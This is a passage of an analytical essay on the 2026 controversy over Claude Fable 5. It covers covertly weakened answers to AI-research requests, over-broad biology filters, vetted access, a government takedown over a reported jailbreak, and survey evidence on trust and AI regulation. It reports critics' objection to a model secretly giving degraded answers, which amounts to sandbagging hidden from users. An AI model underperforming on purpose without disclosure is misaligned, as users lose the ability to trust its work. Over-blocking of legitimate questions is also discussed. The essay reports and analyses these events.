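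Critics found the paragraph within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected several of their posts. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in an "under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier AI research while sabotaging others who tried. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee who co-led its work on an AI scientist, complained that concentrating these abilities would slow science.

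In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert found the visible filters for biology and cybersecurity frustrating, but thought Anthropic was within its rights and consistent in using them. He asked why it had not built the same kind of filter for AI research. In his view, a model that becomes less capable without telling its user is misaligned, meaning it doesn't act as the people relying on it intend. He also said he could no longer trust the best model in the world with his professional work.

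Anthropic gave separate reasons for the restriction and for hiding it. According to its *System Card* (2026), the company feared speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, although it was unsure how serious this danger was. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. In a statement quoted by Willison in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Anthropic said it hid the limits to save time. People can probe a visible filter, so making one robust would have taken longer. With a hidden filter, Anthropic could target requests more narrowly and release the model quickly, with very few false positives.

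Within about two days Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback. Flagged requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice each time, and customers who connect their own software would get a reason for the refusal. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filter.

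### Which complaint mattered most

The critics objected to concealment, self-interest, unequal access and false positives, and Anthropic's change affected these complaints differently.

Concealment can damage trust even among people whom the limits never touch, because users can't tell a deliberately poor answer from an ordinary mistake. Suppose Fable 5 gives a poor answer to 5% of ordinary requests and to every request that Anthropic weakens. The 5% is invented, but the 0.03% is Anthropic's estimate. The probability that any particular poor answer is deliberate is then:

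0.0003 ÷ (0.0003 + 0.9997 × 0.05) ≈ 0.006

An average user who suspected sabotage would therefore be wrong more than 99% of the time. In an organisation where Anthropic weakened 30% of requests, the same calculation gives about 90%. Few people had good reason to be suspicious, but they included many who write about AI for a living. Some developers were already suspicious because, earlier in the year, they had accused Anthropic of quietly making its programming tool, Claude Code, worse.

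Participants in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues preferred a similar kind of refusal, a vague answer that gave no sign that the chatbot was holding back. But they were judging single replies to questions like a request for jokes, and nothing depended on the answers, whereas an engineer who builds on a deliberately weakened answer could waste days. Lambert and the other critics were also reacting to a policy they had read about rather than to a reply. Someone can prefer a vague refusal in a chat and still object to a company's plan to give such refusals secretly.

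Ball's main complaint was that the limits served Anthropic's own interests. Like the block on distillation, they protected Anthropic's business whether or not the danger was real, and Anthropic itself called them "competitive use safeguards" in a later heading of the system card. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, agreed that the motive might be partly competitive but thought that was also a legitimate reason. Few people expect a company to help its competitors. Anthropic might have aroused less suspicion by saying plainly that it would not help them, instead of relying on a safety argument it was unsure of.

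Howard objected to unequal access. If faster AI development is dangerous, Anthropic's own research adds to the danger, yet the limits applied only to other people. Anthropic can answer that it takes more care than its rivals would, which, if true, is a good reason to treat them differently. But outsiders can't easily check this, and the limits could also affect researchers who publish their work and compete with nobody. Anthropic said that its filter was narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research. Lambert replied that the few people affected included those who help the public understand AI from outside the big laboratories.

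False positives were a minor complaint at first because the hidden limits were narrow. Anthropic later made the limits visible, accepting more false positives to end the secrecy.

Since Anthropic dropped the concealment but kept the restriction, the critics' later comments help show what had angered them. Lambert praised the quick change in a note added to his essay on 11 June. He said it dealt with one of his key concerns but did not fully repair the trust Anthropic had broken. Willison also welcomed the change, but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely. Mowshowitz called the concealment a serious mistake that Anthropic had fixed. The change did not address Howard and Neyshabur's objection that Anthropic kept the abilities for itself.

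Concealment therefore seems to have caused most of the uproar, and some people who had been angry about it were willing to tolerate the same restriction once it was visible. But this evidence comes from a handful of prominent people, and social media controversies usually fade within days anyway. Users also had almost no time to try the visible version, because a US government order over a security concern led Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone on 12 June.

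Soon after Fable 5 came back on 1 July, some users complained that it censored basic biology questions, restricted more coding tasks and would cost them more, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Anthropic had added new cybersecurity filters as part of its agreement with the government, so these complaints can't be blamed on the June change. They suggest that ordinary users cared more about whether the model worked and what it cost than about a secret limit that had probably never affected them.

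### How far copyright came into it

Copyright played a small part in the argument. The blogger mkotlikov raised it in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, writing that Anthropic had built its models by "ingesting the open internet" and then treated anyone who did the same to its outputs as a thief. But none of the posts by Lambert, Ball, Howard and Neyshabur that Goldman quotes mentions training data. Lambert's essay does not mention the pirated books either. In it, he criticised Anthropic's accusations of distillation for lacking evidence, and said he would have little sympathy for American companies if the Chinese laboratories were simply paying for Claude and using it normally.

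These critics may have had their own reasons for leaving out copyright, since most people who train language models, including those who publish them for free, rely on scraped text. Lambert had recently worked at AI2, the research institute that created Dolma, one of the three collections of web text that Longpre and colleagues examined in their study of website owners' refusals. A restriction often affects different people from those the developer wronged. A novelist reading the same paragraph in the system card might have thought first of her books, but novelists seldom need help training a language model.

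The critics did accuse Anthropic of a kind of hypocrisy. Howard was in effect saying that the company wanted to slow down everyone's AI research except its own. This charge concerns the same activity that Anthropic was restricting, much as Dominic Cummings broke the lockdown that his own government had imposed. The pirated books have no such connection to who should build powerful AI. The dispute fits the finding that share prices fell further when a company's misconduct contradicted a specific promise. But it is only one case, and Anthropic's critics could easily have had both grievances in mind and mentioned the more recent one.

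### The biology filter

Anthropic openly blocked nearly all biology queries when it launched Fable 5, and later acknowledged it had known this would frustrate people with legitimate questions. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the overblocking became a running joke.

On 7 August the company announced a retrained filter that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Users should now get answers about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology far more often, and doctors should get more help with clinical work. One observer still joked that Fable 5 "refuses to answer how babies are made".

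The 85% figure roughly shows how broad the original filter was. If people were asking the same questions before and after the change, then of every 100 biology requests blocked at launch, Anthropic was willing to answer about 85 two months later. It still wanted to block at most 15. Suppose the true number was 10 and the new filter catches them all. False positives would then have fallen from 90 to 5, a drop of about 94%. The 85% figure is Anthropic's own measurement, and the company didn't publish a breakdown by type of user.

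Professional researchers gained much less than patients and students. Fable 5 still hands over questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, so Anthropic says the model isn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development. A filter that checks only the early steps of some drug projects can't easily tell them from attempts to make a poison. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

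The August update is a fairly clear example of a developer responding to a complaint about a rule without having to address its own reputation. Anthropic let more people ask about their blood tests, but the change did not end the complaint for biologists. The following month, a different Claude model refused to answer Quick's harmless question about saponin.

Biologists may also come to suspect Anthropic's motives, as AI researchers did in June. That month the company started a programme to develop drugs for neglected diseases, and in September it opened a biology laboratory near San Francisco where Claude will control some of the robots, according to Deutscher (2026), *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*. Anthropic also tested its restricted Mythos 5.1 model on designing molecules that attach to a chosen protein, a common first step towards a drug. Half of the model's 12 candidates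 worked, compared with the usual 10% to 15%. A scientist at a small biotechnology company could reasonably ask why Anthropic can research molecular design while blocking her questions about it.

Anthropic told Reuters that it isn't competing with drug and biotechnology companies, and Deutscher doesn't link the laboratory to the filter. The two situations also differ because Anthropic has set up programmes in biology to let outsiders past the filter, which would be odd if it wanted to keep the field for itself.

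### Vetted access for professionals

The underlying model can do the blocked work, so Anthropic can offer it to people it trusts. At first it gave the less restricted version, Mythos 5, only to vetted organisations that defend important software. They got access through a programme that Anthropic had already extended to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. In late August, Anthropic said biology and chemistry researchers were still limited to its weaker Opus models, although it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme.

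Anthropic says that by November, life scientists could apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program and security teams through a Cyber Verification Program. Price doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. For every million tokens, Anthropic charges Mythos 5.2 customers from $8 for the text they send and from $40 for the text the model writes, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5 at launch.

Vetting lets a developer keep a broad filter for the public while allowing approved experts to work. But it addresses false positives partly by making access more unequal. Anthropic describes the programmes as open to vetted organisations, which presumably excludes people who work alone. Its separate subscription plan for scientists accepts only principal investigators, or their equivalents, at academic and non-profit institutions, who can then add the researchers in their laboratories. If the biology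 programme used similar rules, a doctoral student would need her supervisor to apply, and a retired biologist would have no one to apply on their behalf.

Approved users also have less reason to complain about the filter, and they tend to be the people whose complaints have the most influence. Criticism could therefore fall after a company approves a few hundred well-known laboratories, even if the filter remained just as inaccurate for everyone else.

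Neither programme is for people who want to build frontier language models. Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 still lists that work among the triggers for a fallback. Anthropic will let an approved virologist ask questions that might help someone make a weapon, but it offers AI researchers no comparable route. This difference may exist because it is harder to verify that an AI company will be careful than that a virologist will be, but one would also expect it if the limit were mainly about competition.

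### Whether users left

Angry posts are a poor measure of how many customers a company loses. Goldman and DeepLearning.AI describe the complaints about Fable 5 in June and July but give no figures for cancellations or switches to other models. The government's order would complicate any such figures, because for almost three weeks nobody could use Fable 5, whether they approved of Anthropic or not.

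Some of the complaints even suggest that users wanted to stay, since people don't usually demand more of a product they are about to abandon. In July, users objected to a plan under which subscribers could spend only half their usage allowance on Fable 5 and would have to pay separately for more. Anthropic responded by extending subscribers' full access until 12 July.

Fable 5 was also very good. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who studies AI, wrote at the launch that it considerably outperformed basically every other public model he had used. A user who left because they thought Anthropic had behaved badly would have had to accept worse answers elsewhere. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but admitted that its safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy". A user could easily agree with him on both points and tolerate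 the filter for the sake of the answers. Anthropic might have lost more customers over its conduct if a rival's model had been just as good.

The people most likely to leave were probably those who objected most strongly and had the skill to use something else. Lambert wrote that the June dispute had given his peers who build open models a common purpose, because they needed AI they could trust, modify and control. They were building alternatives to Claude before Anthropic offended them, so their reaction is weak evidence about ordinary customers. But a developer's restrictions on users don't work on open models, and the dispute gave some of the people who make those models another reason to continue.

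## Does distrust of developers weaken support for AI safety laws?

Distrust of an AI developer could plausibly raise or lower support for safety laws. People who distrust a developer may reject its filters and still want a law that binds it, or they may decide that its warnings were marketing and that no law is needed.

### Two opposed predictions

The public hears about many of AI's dangers from the companies that build it. If people doubt those companies, they may doubt the dangers too and see less need for rules. But someone who thinks a developer is careless or dishonest also has more reason to want inspectors watching it. Anger at General Motors helped strengthen a car safety law in 1966 for roughly this reason.

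Some invented numbers show when each prediction would hold. Take again the two listeners who hear a developer warn of a danger. The trusting one, who puts its sincerity at 0.7, ends up 0.73 sure that the danger is real, and the suspicious one, who puts it at 0.3, only 0.58 sure. Suppose both think that a sincere developer would control a real danger without any law with probability 0.8, and a self-serving one with probability 0.2. The trusting listener therefore expects voluntary control with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and the suspicious one with probability 0.38. The probability of a real danger that the developer leaves uncontrolled is:

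Trusting listener: 0.73 × (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.28

Suspicious listener: 0.58 × (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.36

The suspicious listener has more reason to want a law, although she is less sure that there is anything to fear. The result reverses if both listeners think a developer's character has little effect on its behavior. If a self-serving developer would control the danger with probability 0.7, perhaps because accidents are bad for business, the figures become 0.17 for the trusting listener and 0.16 for the suspicious one, so distrust slightly weakens the case for a law. The example assumes that the law would work, so it leaves out people who also distrust the government.

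### What Americans say they want

Americans strongly distrust AI companies and strongly support regulating them. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports the polling company's survey of 1,690 US adults from 18 to 29 June 2026. Only 9% believed that AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Yet 89% agreed that companies should have to let independent third parties review their most powerful models, and 89% agreed that companies should have to publish their safety test results. In addition, 81% supported giving the government power to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. Democrats and Republicans differed by no more than four percentage points on any of these.

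If everyone answered both questions, at least 43 + 89 − 100 = 32% of the sample thought the companies' proposals were self-serving and also wanted independent review. That is about three quarters of the people who distrusted the companies. But the totals don't show whether distrust raised or lowered support. Review could have been supported by 74% of the distrustful group and everyone else, or by all of the distrustful group and only 81% of the others.

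The figures probably overstate how firmly people hold these views. The question about blocking presupposed that someone had found a risk, and the proposals, as Verasight summarises them, mentioned no drawbacks such as a longer wait for better models. The survey also took place while a government order was keeping Anthropic's Fable 5 offline, so AI safety was in the news.

When Verasight asked who should have the final say in a dispute over AI safety, 49% chose the US government and 15% the companies. Asked whom they trusted more to judge whether a model was safe, 30% chose the government and 14% Anthropic. More than half chose neither, so the government's lead doesn't mean most people trust it.

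An earlier survey shows the same reluctance to choose. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 US adults for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* in March and April 2025, through a panel run by the research institute RAND. They asked how important it was that somebody monitor the most capable AI systems for safety, with oversight from "a responsible entity" such as the government or a non-profit organisation. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated this six or higher and 48% rated it ten. The wording favoured high ratings, since few people would object to oversight by a responsible entity.

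Sargent and colleagues then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose a kind of organisation, more than half preferred a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business. Each extra point of importance that people gave to monitoring was associated with 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership instead of "none of the above", and 9% lower odds of choosing private firms. But the question combined running an AI system with supervising it, and a person might want a private firm to run it and a government agency to supervise it.

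### Trust in companies and trust in government

A better test is whether people who distrust AI companies want stricter rules than people who trust them. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examined this with a survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023. The survey had three questions on trust in AI companies, including one on whether the makers of large language models put safety over profits. It also covered support for slowing AI development and for banning some kinds of advanced AI, such as systems smarter than humans.

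The table shows how many standard deviations support changed for each standard deviation increase in trust, controlling for age, gender, income, politics, the other kinds of trust and several other characteristics. The right-hand figure in each pair also controls for how dangerous people thought AI was.

| Trust in | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | −0.27 / −0.14 | −0.11 / no clear link |
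| AI technology | −0.37 / −0.18 | −0.39 / −0.16 |
| Government | +0.23 / +0.16 | +0.20 / +0.12 |

People who trusted the companies less wanted more restriction, as the outside-control prediction implies, but people who trusted the government less wanted less. The same people often distrust both, and the three-question measure of trust in companies had a correlation of 0.68 with a single question about trust in governments. If the links in the table are causal, a scandal that lowered trust in AI companies by one standard deviation would raise support for slowing AI by 0.27. If it also lowered trust in government by the same amount, the net gain would be only 0.04. A scandal about pirated books probably wouldn't lower trust in government, but a belief that AI companies control the regulators might. The government measure also included whether people thought governments had the power to regulate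 AI. When Bullock and colleagues used only the question about trust, the link with support was much weaker (+0.09 for both policies).

In this survey, the link between distrust of AI companies and support for slowing AI halved when perceived danger was held constant, and the link between distrust and support for bans disappeared. Distrust may lead people to see more danger, which then makes them want rules. If distrust mainly discredited warnings, it should lead people to see less danger. But people who fear AI for other reasons may also come to distrust the companies that make it, and this survey can't separate the two explanations.

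### Experiments on who proposes a rule

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) describe an experiment that varied whether companies or governments write the rules for AI. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. The survey used a conjoint design, in which people choose between proposals with randomly assigned features. This randomization makes it possible to measure how each feature affects people's choices.

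The proposals varied in purpose (strengthening people's safety or innovation), authorship (government authorities or technology firms) and scope (national or international). Each participant compared nine pairs, three each about AI at work, in policing and in war. Authorship was assigned at random, so the technology firms' proposals were otherwise much like the rest, and if people chose them less often, the firms' authorship was the reason.

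The researchers calculated how often people chose proposals with each feature, which would be 50% of the time if nobody cared about that feature. People chose about 56% of the safety proposals and 44% of the innovation proposals, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gap between government and company proposals was only about 3 points. That figure slightly understates people's preferences, because both proposals had the same kind of author in about 43% of pairs. When the authors differed, people chose the government's proposal about 53% of the time and the companies' proposal about 47% of the time.

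Safety proposals also kept nearly all their appeal when companies wrote them. The advantage of a safety purpose was only one or two percentage points larger when governments wrote the proposals, and this difference was too small to be clear in one of the two analyses. The difference should have been much larger if people automatically dismissed safety rules from companies.

However, the experiment gave the technology firms no names or history, so a participant who pictured a competent engineering company wasn't reacting to hypocrisy. Preferences also varied by country, with Brazilians slightly favouring company authors and people in China, Germany, Britain and the United States favouring governments. People with little confidence in technology companies preferred government authors more strongly, but even those with high confidence slightly preferred them.

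Lundgren and Tallberg also asked all respondents whether AI requires regulation. The average answer was 5.28 on a seven-point scale, and trust in technology firms made no clear difference to it. The American survey from 2023 did find a link, but much of it disappeared when perceived risk was held constant, as it was in Lundgren and Tallberg's analysis. The questions also differed. Someone who trusts technology firms can easily agree that AI needs some regulation while opposing a ban.

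Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. In a small experiment, Verasight asked about the proposal and named Sanders to only some respondents, chosen at random. Support was 69% without his name and 64% with it, and among Republicans it fell from 59% to 48%. If half the sample saw each version, the overall difference has a margin of error of about five points, so it could be close to zero. The proposal is about sharing wealth, not safety, and Sanders is a politician rather than a developer, but the result suggests that an unwelcome sponsor can reduce support for a proposal without losing its majority.

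### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics in politics call self-serving rules "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself instead of the public. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. By August 2026 he was warning against "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American driver-licensing offices known for long queues. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Sacks thinks Anthropic wants rules so strict that only Anthropic can easily comply with them, and that such rules would eliminate start-ups and open models.

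Many specialists worry about the opposite, that companies will get weak rules or none. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, mostly in the United States, in January and February 2024. They approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts feared weak or absent rules, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. One of those three said this wasn't yet a goal because developers had not yet commercialised their products successfully. That is no longer true. Kahn's newsletter reports that by August 2026 Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year.

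The experts described subtler methods than bribery or threats. They mentioned agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, which includes publishing a voluntary safety policy that legislators later take as their starting point. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, because it would cost them little and force competitors to match it. But most experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy by the time of the interviews. Wei and colleagues also point out that some accusations of capture come from companies that would benefit if people believed them.

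This definition of capture requires both industry influence and an outcome that harms the public interest, so a company's profit from a rule isn't enough to show capture. Kahn gives the example of food safety rules. Large restaurant chains probably find them easier to follow than small cafés do, but the public is still better off with the rules, and more than 3,000 restaurants compete under them in San Francisco.

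In August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to criticism from the investor Gavin Baker by writing that the company tries hard to propose rules that slow leading developers and favour smaller ones. Its published proposals partly support this claim. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) recommends testing and disclosure duties only for developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A typical start-up would be exempt, but a fast-growing rival would soon be covered.

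Under the same framework, the government would create channels for developers to report distillation attacks to an agency and to each other. This would help keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it would also help Anthropic against its competitors. Distrust is a good reason to read such details closely, but it isn't enough to judge them by. A legislator could reasonably accept the testing duties and look harder at the part on distillation, without deciding whether Anthropic is sincere.

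### The order against Fable 5

Two events in June 2026 made it easier to accuse Anthropic of supporting strong rules only in theory. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Urges Governments to Secure Power to Halt Dangerous AI* reports that on 10 June, the day after releasing Fable 5, the company urged governments to secure the legal authority to block dangerous AI models. On 12 June the US government forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline, and the company objected.

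Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that on the evening of 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called the administration. According to a source at Anthropic, officials rang the company at 1 p.m. the next day and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, without explaining the threat. Anthropic didn't, and that evening the government used its export control powers to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by shutting the models down for everyone.

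In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said other public models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. The company argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, no leading developer could release a new model. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

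Anthropic's critics thought it had brought the order on itself. *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, a blog post by SE Gyges (2026), argued that the company had directly asked for such an order, and quoted an essay by Amodei from a few days earlier that called for a government power to block models. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* noted that some people saw "poetic justice" in the order. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the order would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

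The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* raised a more substantial objection. Anthropic itself had judged Mythos 5, which lacks Fable 5's safeguards, too dangerous to release to the public, so Fable 5 might be dangerous too if people could easily get around those safeguards. This is a good argument if the jailbreak gave access to the abilities that had worried Anthropic. Anthropic said the jailbreak didn't. The company had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed well out of proportion to it.

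The charge of hypocrisy is weak when the June order is compared with the framework Anthropic had proposed two days earlier. Under the framework, independent evaluators examine a model, and an agency acts if they find a significant risk of catastrophe or if the developer has skipped a required step. To guard against misuse of this power, Anthropic suggested that the agency might have to go to court, might be unable to act on its own assessment of the risk, and would have to treat all developers alike. In June, officials acted within a day, against one company, without a court or a published evaluation. A company can support regulation and still object to an order issued in that way.

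But the framework presents these protections as options that legislators can mix, not as conditions for its support. One option would let the agency act at once against an imminent catastrophic risk and have a court review the decision afterwards. A government that believed Amazon's warning could argue that it faced such a risk. The dispute is therefore mainly about how serious the jailbreak was, which the public had little way to judge. Helen Toner told Axios that testing in the middle of a release would face pressure to be quick and could easily be rushed. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she recommended regularly assessing each company's most capable models instead, perhaps every quarter.

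*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that by 1 July Anthropic had restored Fable 5 and promised to let federal authorities test future models before release. Distrust of the company evidently hadn't protected it from regulation, and some officials used its supposed overconfidence to justify the order. But the two sides had other quarrels, and earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The officials Axios quoted complained about security and didn't mention training data.

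### The leaked draft bill

In October critics accused Anthropic of asking for too little regulation. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's terms. Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the company's June framework, but the two differ in important ways.

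| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers that could justify a block | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen them | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Level of danger | A significant risk of catastrophic harm | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
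| Evaluators | Financially independent of the developer, perhaps with a licence | Registered with the Commerce Department; the developer may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| State AI laws | Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework | The bill would override some of them |

The word "imminent" may be the most important change. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon within two years poses a significant risk, but it is hard to prove the harm is about to happen. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government would have to prove its case to a court, and that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry".

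Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and found it much weaker. He thought it might even make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. This is plausible because the government's June order used export controls to take Fable 5 offline within hours, which it could not do again if it first had to prove an imminent danger in court. Hashim thought the draft read as though the company's business interests had won, though a sympathetic reader could see it as a way to prevent another hasty order.

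Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that policymakers had wanted to see what the framework would look like as a bill. He said the company had shared the draft with only a few congressional offices and that the draft left out some things Anthropic wants in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that circulating a bill shows legislators what a company is asking for. If he is right, a weak first offer from a company known for safety could become the most that Congress considers.

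Anthropic admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, Stanciuc reports. In December Amodei acknowledged mistakes, saying that he had not read the text himself and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. That may clear him of deliberately writing a weak bill, but it is an awkward admission about a proposal on catastrophic risk.

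This is a more serious inconsistency than the one in June, because Anthropic wrote the draft itself and its spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies". Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, noted that the company, long seen as the lab that promoted safety, was now on the defensive. Yet Anthropic's angriest critics wanted stronger rules. They already believed that AI was dangerous, so losing faith in Anthropic was no reason for them to abandon regulation. Sacks, who already opposed strict rules, used his distrust of Anthropic to argue against them. Distrust seems to have led people on both sides to argue harder for what they already wanted. People with no settled view might react differently, but neither dispute provides much evidence about them.

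### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people learn about a developer's use of pirated books, or its data practices in general, and then rate their support for safety restrictions. The seven-country study varied who wrote a rule, but not what the writers had done before. Verasight's respondents doubted the companies' motives, but the survey doesn't show how many had heard of the copyright disputes or cared about them.

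Correlations can't fill the gap, because people's fear of AI may produce both their distrust of developers and their support for rules. The figures from Bullock and colleagues show how large this problem could be. Trust in AI companies had a correlation of −0.39 with perceived danger, and perceived danger had a correlation of 0.64 with support for bans. If fear of AI were the only reason that trust and support were related, the expected correlation between them would be:

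−0.39 × 0.64 ≈ −0.25

The actual correlation between trust in companies and support for bans was −0.26, so trust might have no effect on that support. But the same numbers would appear if distrust made people more afraid and fear made them want bans, in which case a scandal that lowered trust would increase support. For slowing AI, the same calculation gives −0.23, while the actual correlation was −0.41, so fear alone explains a little over half of it. Other attitudes, such as a general dislike of big business, could explain some of the rest.

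Even if trust were proven to affect support for AI safety laws, we still wouldn't know how copying authors' work affects trust. Someone can think a company is dishonest in its dealings with authors and competent at preventing cyberattacks. The 2023 survey's questions were about safety, profit and control, and a story about pirated books might hardly change people's answers.

An experiment would also have to measure support for each restriction separately. After reading about the books, a participant might be more supportive of an outside audit of Anthropic but less willing to accept its biology filter or its ban on distillation. Combining these answers into one score for "support for AI safety" could cancel out the changes. Some participants should read about an unrelated scandal, such as tax avoidance, because otherwise a reaction to any bad news about a company might look like a reaction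 to hypocrisy.

In Verasight's survey, 81% of people supported a power to block unsafe models. With support at that level, researchers would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in support of five percentage points.

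## What could make safety restrictions more acceptable?

A remedy that satisfies a biologist whose question was blocked may do nothing for a novelist whose book was pirated or a voter who doubts a company's warnings. Most proposed remedies already exist in some form, but researchers have tested them mainly in other settings, such as taxi rides, factories and village meetings, so their effect on AI restrictions is partly guesswork.

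### Paying for data and letting owners refuse

Authors who say that developers took their work want payment and a practical way to refuse. Large copyright owners can now get paid. OpenAI agreed in 2024 to pay the newspaper publisher News Corp a reported $250 million over five years, and Amazon made a deal with the New York Times in 2025. Individual authors rarely receive an offer, but in late 2024 HarperCollins asked some non-fiction authors whether an AI company could train on their books for three years. Authors could refuse, and those who agreed would get half of the $5,000 fee for each book.

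At $5,000 each, getting permission first for the 482,460 books in the Bartz settlement would cost roughly $2.4 billion for three years, or $0.8 billion a year. This is a little over 1% of the $65 billion a year that Anthropic was earning by August 2026. The company could not have paid it in 2021, when it started downloading books and had raised $124 million in its first funding round. The estimate leaves out the work of finding the owners, some of whom would refuse or ask for more.

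Opt-outs are less developed. European law lets companies copy text for training unless the owner has reserved the right, and since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting such reservations. A licensing standard called Really Simple Licensing, launched in September 2025, lets websites use their robots.txt files to state a price or conditions instead of only refusing. In May 2024, OpenAI announced a tool that would let creators register their works and exclude them from training, but it did not have the tool ready by 2025 as planned. Many creators object to having to opt out at all. When the British government consulted on the question, 88% of respondents to its online survey wanted developers to need a licence in every case, and 3% supported the government's preferred opt-out. The respondents chose to take part, and many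 had a financial interest in the outcome.

Nobody seems to have measured whether licensing makes people trust a developer more or accept its safety rules. Adobe's experience is not encouraging. The company promoted its image generator, Firefly, as a model trained on licensed and public-domain pictures, and paid contributors a bonus. In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the training images had come from AI generators, including a rival's. Two months later, a change in Adobe's terms infuriated artists, who feared it would let the company train on their private work. Adobe denied this and rewrote the terms. Paying for pictures had evidently done little to make these artists trust the company, though they might have been angrier with one that had paid nobody.

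Paying afterwards can also look like buying permission. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began fining parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents at those six roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that the fine led parents to see lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the teachers. A developer might likewise conclude from the Bartz settlement that it can pirate a book and pay about $3,000 several years later, and only if someone sues. Asking first and accepting refusals avoids this objection. Doing so would mainly help people accept a developer's complaints about rivals who copy its models. It would do very little to make a biologist more willing to accept a blocked question.

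### Keeping the rule it asks others to keep

Developers could make safety restrictions more acceptable to people who object to a double standard by following the restrictions themselves. The best evidence that this helps comes from the climate surveys, in which a researcher with a large carbon footprint lost much less support if they had since reduced it.

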